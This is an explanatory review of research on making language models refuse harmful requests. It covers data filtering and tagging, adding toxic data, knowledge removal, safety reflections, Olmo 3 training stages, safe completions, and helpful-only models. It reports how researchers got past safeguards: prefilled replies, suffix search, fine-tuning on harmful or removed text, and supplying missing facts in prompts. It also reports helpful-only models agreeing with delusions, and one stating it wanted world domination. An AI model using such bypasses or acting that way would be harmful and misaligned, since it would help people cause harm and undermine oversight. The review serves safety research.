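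The last step relies on the tags working together with SafeBeam. In a later comparison, Li, Tang and colleagues describe the tags as substantially less effective without it. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can generate text without SafeBeam, so 20 percent may be a better guide to how such a model would behave. The tags also had to be in the pretraining data to work well. When the researchers added them only during instruction tuning, the rate after the maths tuning was about 30 percent.

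Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, followed this up with models of the same size. They pretrained four models on harmless pages and added the treated text from the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent or never. With ordinary generation, the base model that never received treated text was the least safe, and the two that received it after 20 or 60 percent were the safest. This supports adding treated text over removal alone, but it doesn't confirm that removal is worse than doing nothing, because none of the four models trained on untreated harmful pages.

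Removing harmful pages may also reduce a model's factual knowledge. The model trained only on harmless pages answered 6.0 percent of one set of trivia questions correctly, while the model trained on the treated text from the start answered 12.7 percent. Their averages across seven tests differed by only about a point.

*Safety Pretraining* mentions a modest increase in over-refusal in its introduction, but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found no increase. In the follow-up, models trained on the treated text early complied slightly more often with harmless requests from Alpaca under ordinary generation, but refused them slightly more often with SafeBeam. The over-refusal therefore probably occurs because SafeBeam drops replies that the model associates with the tag, and a developer could avoid it by giving up some of the protection.

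### Adding toxic text on purpose

If models need to see harmful text to learn how to handle it, adding more might help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained versions of the small open model Olmo-1B on the same amount of text from C4, the cleaned web collection. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, raising the posts' share of the data by five percentage points from one version to the next, up to a quarter.

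The researchers then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which pushes a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. They scored the results with Perspective API, here on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the scores on ToxiGen, a set of benign and toxic statements about minority groups that the models had to continue:

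| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment brought its toxicity score below the clean model's. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10 percent of the data. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's.

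The proposed reason concerns how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers measured this overlap, which they call entanglement, as follows:

entanglement of a concept = largest |cosine similarity| between its direction and that of any other concept

In a toy model that had to learn 12 patterns in only four dimensions, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text may represent toxicity along a direction it also uses for unrelated things. Suppressing that direction would then damage unrelated output too. With more examples, the direction would become more distinct and easier to suppress.

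Some evidence from Olmo supports this explanation. Classifiers trained on the activations of the model with 25 percent 4chan data detected toxic statements about one percentage point more accurately on average than those trained on the clean model's, and more parts of the 4chan model gave especially high accuracy. But strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general text prediction more than the clean model's, which a less entangled direction should have prevented. Weak steering supports the explanation better, because it greatly reduced toxicity with almost no damage.

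The instruction tuning row is the most relevant to harmful compliance, and it shows a benefit of less than two points. Toxicity also differs from compliance. The researchers attacked the models with an automated search for text to append to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time on the clean model and 82 percent on the one with 10 percent 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates were 46 and 38.5 percent. Toxic pretraining data may make a later correction more effective, but it provided no protection by itself.

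### Removing dangerous knowledge

The best results for removal come from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document flagged by the word list described earlier, without using a classifier to check whether any were harmless.

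The researchers tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology. After they excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model got 43 percent right and the filtered ones got 34 or 35 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When the models weren't shown the options together, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

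The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models protected by later training, whose safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. Tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. These results are what one would expect if the models had never learned it. The earlier work on wrappers, by contrast, found that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities, which further training can quickly bring back.

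O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run that many steps can run more. The researchers suggest that finding suitable text may be the greater obstacle. The collection they used and its tests together cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

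Putting the missing information in the prompt is a simpler way around the filter. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A chatbot with web search could therefore recover some of what filtering removed, although a user with the same search tool could often find it without the chatbot. Circuit breaking, later training that disrupts a model's activations on a chosen subject, prevented the models from using the summaries. No defence worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the summaries.

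Rathi and Radford filtered more precisely, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

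### Whether filtering leaves willingness intact

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering removes knowledge but not propensities such as toxicity or compliance. They couldn't test the claim about propensities on their own models, because they hadn't tuned them to follow instructions and measured only the models' knowledge. In the earlier example of the fake doctor's note, filtering lowers the share of attempts that would work but may not change the share of requests the model attempts.

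To test willingness, they took two tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. Further tuning on harmful answers removed the filtered model's refusals almost as easily as the ordinary model's. The filtered model was also much more vulnerable than the ordinary one to prompts that began with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The models were small, but the results agree with the proposal.

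Training only on the safest pages did not lower the attack success rate. In the 4chan study, however, the clean base model was less toxic than the others, so the choice of pretraining data did affect how a model tended to behave. The clean model lost this advantage only once the researchers began to correct the models.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer counterexample in *Alignment Pretraining*. They removed most discussion of AI from the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then asked it to choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action for an AI assistant. It chose misbehaviour 31 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained on unfiltered data. Removing text can therefore change how a model is disposed to act, so the proposal is too sweeping. But adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well lowered the rate to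 9 percent without any filtering. Choosing an option in a hypothetical dilemma is also quite different from answering a user's request for burglary advice.

Filtering might do little about a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, because the model can pick up that willingness indirectly, from harmless demonstrations, without any harmful text in pretraining. Filtering out forum threads in which people help each other commit crimes still leaves the general pattern of questions and answers, which can't be removed without ruining the model. The filter may also remove replies in which people object.

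A model that knows nothing about a subject may be hard to teach to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The version with medical tokens removed from its pretraining data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't noticeably refuse more of the others. The version with whole documents removed refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

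Their explanation is that a model can distinguish familiar words from medical words it has rarely or never learned to predict. Abuse lacks this cue because it consists largely of ordinary words. This would reconcile their result with the 4chan study. It also means the refusals are crude. Classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily teach such a model to refuse one and discuss the other.

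### Harmful answers from harmless facts

Removing dangerous knowledge is harder if a model can infer it from the remaining data. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. They classed a sentence saying that a drug causes heart failure as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. They classed a sentence as harmful if it named a drug in answer to someone who wants to cause heart failure, even though it contains the same fact, stated from effect to drug instead of from drug to effect.

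They pretrained small models on different versions of the data and trained all of them to refuse harmful requests. They then tried to get harmful answers, either by writing the start of the model's reply or by tuning the model further on harmless data:

| Treatment of the data | Success when attackers start the reply | Success after harmless tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
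| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of harmful effects removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful sentences removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Even when the data contained no harmful sentences, the models could often infer harmful information by reversing harmless ones. Removing every mention of a harmful effect prevented this but lowered accuracy on safe questions from about 73 to 54 percent. People who filter real pretraining data face the same tradeoff, though reversing one fact is much easier than working out a laboratory procedure. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* may have succeeded partly because it was broad.

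The safety reflections in the last row are short verdicts inserted throughout the training text. In their main experiment, the researchers split real web pages into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labelled each one safe or unsafe. An unsafe verdict also included the type of harm and was followed by a marker that ended the text. This trained the model to judge what it had just produced and to stop if the verdict was unsafe. The researchers added the same verdicts to the demonstrations used for instruction tuning.

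One experiment compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with reflections to an ordinary one and to the released model from *Safety Pretraining*. Initially, all three refused nearly all direct harmful requests. After tuning on harmful answers, the model trained with reflections complied with 7 percent of requests, while the other two complied with more than 75 percent.

That low rate depended on two precautions. The researchers mixed 30 of each model's original tuning examples into the attacker's data. They also began each of the reflection model's replies with the marker that opens a verdict, which prompted the model to give one. Without these precautions, the reflection model's rate rose to 79.5 percent after harmful tuning and to about 21 percent after tuning on harmless maths. A company that controls how customers tune and run its model could enforce both precautions, but someone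 who has downloaded the model can drop them.

Putting the reflections in the pretraining data worked somewhat better than adding them only during tuning. The model recognised 91 percent of unsafe replies, compared with 80 percent, and continued to give verdicts for longer under harmful tuning. Both versions withstood harmless tuning well when the precautions were in place.

### Whether later tuning erodes what earlier training instilled

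In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) examined how well a value survives instruction tuning on hand-written answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on 3,000 synthetic examples about compassion for animals. They then tuned one copy on 5,000 demonstrations from Dolly and another on 5,000 coding examples. On 30 English questions, the model's compassion score was 60.2 percent before tuning, 35.7 percent after tuning on Dolly and 65.2 percent after tuning on the coding examples.

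One question came from a farmer who was considering culling wild horses. The copy tuned on Dolly recommended culling and fencing, and gave a budget, but didn't mention the horses' welfare. The copy tuned on code also listed culling, but discussed how to do it humanely and suggested fertility control and adoption.

The researchers conclude that training for helpfulness displaces such values, but the drop in the score is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The Dolly copy's score on the test's control questions also fell, from 56 to 22 percent, so it may just have become worse at answering. Its reply in the example about the horses was also much shorter, which left less room for ethical considerations.

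A second benchmark, on general moral reasoning, gave inconsistent results. The coding copy led by 25.5 points in one run on 67 English questions, but by only 2.8 in another run on the same questions. Reinforcement learning on other data produced a similar difference in compassion, with scores of 15.4 percent for helpfulness and 30.3 percent for coding. But the researchers used a different reward model for each, so the subject of the training data may not have caused the difference.

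Tice and colleagues found that an effect of pretraining can survive much more tuning than this. They instruction-tuned their models on 2.15 million conversations and then gave them preference training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on extra examples of well-behaved AI chose misbehaviour 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. The extra examples made up about 1 percent of the pretraining data, or more than 5 billion tokens, which may be why their effect lasted longer than that of 3,000 examples about animals. The later training also included 150,000 safety examples, so it was less likely to work against what the model had already learned.

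## How developers now train models to decline after teaching them to comply

When OpenAI released InstructGPT in 2022, it described getting models to refuse as an open research problem. Developers who publish their methods now usually mix safety examples into the demonstrations, so a model learns to answer most requests and decline others in the same stage of training. Later stages can strengthen or weaken its refusals.

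### Safety after each stage of training

Developers rarely release the intermediate versions of a model. The Allen Institute for AI released them for Olmo 3, its open family of models, so outsiders can test the effect of each training stage. The institute trained Olmo 3 on demonstrations first, then used preference training, then reinforcement learning, the same order that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes for the previous generation.

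Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sent the 7-billion-parameter models 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, a similar benchmark. A Claude model judged whether each answer gave real help. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version writes out its reasoning first. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

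| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (same for both) | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After demonstrations | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

For the Instruct version, the demonstrations produced the entire net gain in safety. They cut unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench by 36 points, and the later stages added back about one point. On AILuminate, the later stages doubled the number of unsafe answers, from about 58 to about 118.

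The base model received the requests as plain text to continue, so its rates aren't strictly comparable with the others. Some of its replies probably counted as safe only because they rambled. But tuning made the model much better at answering, so incoherence can't explain why its harmful answers disappeared.

The most likely cause is the safety examples. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), about 90,000 of the Think version's 2.27 million demonstrations used requests from three safety collections, with answers written by DeepSeek R1. That is 4 percent of the data, within the range that Bianchi and colleagues found sufficient for a large improvement. A breakdown by Tice and colleagues shows that the Instruct version's demonstrations also include safety data, including nearly 11,000 examples from one of the same collections. Latif and colleagues had no version tuned without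 the safety examples, so they couldn't measure how much of the fall those examples caused.

They did test five versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without demonstrations. On SORRY-Bench, the one trained on general requests gave unsafe answers 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 39.0 percent for the base model. The one trained on mathematics scored 35.1 percent, and the one trained to follow precise instructions scored only 10.3 percent. So a model can become more willing to follow harmful requests without imitating any written answers, but this depends heavily on what the training rewards. The lowest figure may be a poor measure of refusals, since a reply that satisfies the wording of an instruction without giving real help would count as safe.

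#### Why preference training can help or hurt

Preference training made both versions of Olmo 3 less safe in these tests. How the developers built the comparisons may explain this, at least for the Think version. For each request, the preferred answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. About 6 percent of the requests came from the safety collections, but the developers meant the pairs to contrast a capable model with a weak one. If both models complied with a harmful request, training would have favoured the more competent harmful answer.

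The developers themselves reported different results for this stage. Their average safety score for the Think version rose from 65.8 after training on demonstrations to 67.7 after preference training and 70.7 at the end. The developers used different tests, so both sets of results could be accurate for the requests they cover.

Preference training worked better in an experiment designed around safety. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tuned the base version of Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, on a mixture of refusals, answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. They then had the tuned model write several answers of its own and used these for preference training. Lower scores are better in this table:

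| Version of Apertus 8B | Harmful requests (AyaRT) | Toxicity (PolyTox) | Over-refusal (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.2 | 45.9 | 2.1 |
| After demonstrations | 1.4 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| After preference training | 0.1 | 7.1 | 23.7 |

Demonstrations again produced most of the improvement, 89 percent of it on the first test and 81 percent on the second. The rise in over-refusal is less serious than it looks, because the researchers judged about a fifth of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless requests to be harmful. On harmless requests the researchers built from HarmBench, preference training lowered over-refusal from 13.5 to 7.7 percent.

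#### Where the refusals fail to carry over

A model can refuse harmful requests much less reliably in other languages than in English. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave no harmful answers to 200 HarmBench requests in English, but gave them 13.7 percent of the time when sent reworked versions of the same requests in dozens of other languages. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers more often in English (13.0 percent) than in the other languages (5.3 percent). Testing only in English can therefore understate or overstate how often a model gives harmful answers in other languages.

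Reasoning can weaken refusals too. The Think version of Olmo 3 was less safe than the Instruct version at every stage, but the two also had different training data. Qwen3 models allow a better comparison because users can turn reasoning on or off in the same model. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes and found that turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers in all of them, by 1.7 to 9.1 points. The smallest increase, in the largest model, could be due to chance.

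They also tried to repair a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, with further training that rewarded it for declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. They used only 15 requests of each kind. The rate of unsafe responses fell from 15.4 to 9.9 percent, and the model's score on a mathematics test barely changed. However, the same Claude model scored the answers in training and in the final test, so some of the gain may be specific to how that model scores answers.

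### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has moved away from training its models to either answer or refuse each request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that the old approach depends too much on what a request implies about the user. In their example, two requests are for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording.

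Such requests are called dual-use, because the same information can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In 2022, OpenAI said it had not yet trained InstructGPT to refuse, partly because of this kind of uncertainty about context. Its new method, which it used for GPT-5, is based on whether the answer itself would make harm easier.

Training still begins with demonstrations. A reasoning model receives a request together with OpenAI's written policy and produces a full answer, general guidance without dangerous details, or a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. A second model discards unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns from the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them without seeing the policy, so it has to learn the policy's content.

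Reinforcement learning follows, with this reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by offering a useful alternative and a clear explanation. Some invented scores show how the formula treats different replies to a dangerous request:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
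| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial instructions with a minor violation | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a useful, safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The formula multiplies the scores, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is. InstructGPT's contractors, by contrast, had put helpfulness first when ranking answers. The formula also rewards answers that do more than apologise.

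#### Results of the new method

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, the model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe as the other on plainly harmless or malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over one point on a scale from 1 to 4.

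Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2. The human ratings are more informative. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53 percent of the time and the other model's 30 percent, and rated the rest as ties.

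GPT-5 improved on o3 by more, gaining 9 points in safety on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Those models differ in many other ways, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to the safety method. GPT-5's failures were also less serious. On requests related to biological weapons, a grader rated 14.7 percent of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

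#### The Beam model

Reflection, an American AI company, counts redirections along with refusals in the main safety figure for Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. So it fails to turn away about one harmful request in nine and fails to comply with nearly one harmless request in five.

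Reflection divides the later training among specialised versions of the model, which it calls experts, and then merges them through on-policy distillation. The model in training writes its own replies, and an expert, as its teacher, supplies the probability it would have given each token. Safety also has its own reinforcement learning stage. In principle, a developer could use a separate teacher to strengthen refusals without retraining the experts in coding or mathematics. The published percentages describe only the finished model, so they don't show whether this works better than mixing safety examples into the demonstrations.

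### Whether models adjust their help to the user's intent

A model that gives safe completions should help fully when a request is harmless, hold back dangerous details when the purpose is unclear, and decline when the user plainly means harm. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 115 sets of requests written with GPT-5.4. Each set has a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, differing only in apparent intent, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version.

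They tested 20 models and scored each answer for usefulness, counting unsafe answers as zero. This scoring is essentially OpenAI's reward, with safety as a yes or no. GPT-5.4 came first with an average of 0.56 out of 1, and the average for all the models was 0.42. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the requests. Low scores are partly unavoidable, since a safe answer to a malicious request can seldom be very useful.

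Each set of prompts contained rewordings of one dual-use request. On average, models answered every wording safely in 53 percent of sets and none safely in 21 percent. In the other 25 percent, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. Training based on judging the output was supposed to reduce this dependence, but most of the models tested probably had some other kind of safety training.

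Giving only general information was less safe than one might expect. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the replies to dual-use requests by the kind of help they gave:

| Kind of help | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| General information on the original subject | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |

A general explanation can still reveal a weak point or a method that works. But the table doesn't show that general answers are more dangerous than direct ones, because models may give general answers to requests that were riskier to begin with. The figure for safer versions of the task has the same problem, though that gap is large enough to suggest that changing the task helps.

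Across all three versions of a task, models were safest when users asked for plans or procedures and less safe when users asked for explanations or help with a fault. The models may have learned to be more cautious about step-by-step instructions than about harm itself.

To find out why models gave unsafe answers, the researchers then showed each model the dual-use requests it had handled badly and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had originally given unsafe details. Recognising the risk was evidently not enough to make it answer safely, and In and colleagues had found the same with smaller reasoning models.

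These results rely on harm scores from another model, which were least reliable for dual-use requests. In a check on one model's answers, the grading model's scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 on a four-level scale, while a single human's scores typically differed from those of the other humans by 0.56.

### Models trained to comply with everything

Some developers also train helpful-only models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, so that researchers can find out what a model can do without refusals getting in the way. This matters in tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The June 2026 paper whose base-model experiments were described earlier is mainly about the side effects of this training.

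The researchers tested five existing models. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two, Jinx and a model with its refusal direction removed, were derived from Qwen.

Even after this training, the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often declined harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx about harmful answers the models had just given, both expressed regret and called the answers inappropriate. They had learned to comply more often, but not to describe themselves as assistants that help with anything. Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse.

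Other effects were unrelated to harmful requests. Most of the models agreed with users who expressed delusions, as if they had learned not to challenge anything a user said. Jinx sometimes suggested crimes in response to ordinary questions and said it wanted world domination. Sonnet 4's problems were milder and less frequent, usually statements that it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

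Outsiders don't know how developers trained most of these models, so the researchers also trained three of their own to comply with harmful requests. These showed many of the same problems, including regret, agreeing with delusions and some broader misbehaviour. Models that also learned a consistent helpful-only character had fewer of these problems but still often went along with delusions.

#### The test with harmless data

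To test whether fine-tuning alone could have caused this, the researchers repeated the supervised part of the training with the same amount of harmless data in place of the data about harmful requests. The models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no extreme misbehaviour, so the compliance data caused at least the increased compliance and the extreme misbehaviour. The researchers reported no results from this test for regret or agreement with delusions.

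This fits OpenAI's report on emergent misalignment, which found that fine-tuning a model to give incorrect answers in a single subject makes it misbehave much more widely, while fine-tuning it to give correct ones does not. Ordinary instruction tuning consists mostly of correct, harmless answers, so neither study suggests that it gives a model harmful aims. If a model tuned this way explains how to burgle a house, it may simply be doing what the user asked.

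The test is weaker evidence that ordinary tuning does not weaken refusals, since tuning on Dolly had greatly weakened refusals in other chat models. The 2026 test used newer models, which may have had more thorough safety training, and its harmless data may have resembled harmful requests less than Dolly does. The result also does not show how the same harmless data would affect a base model.
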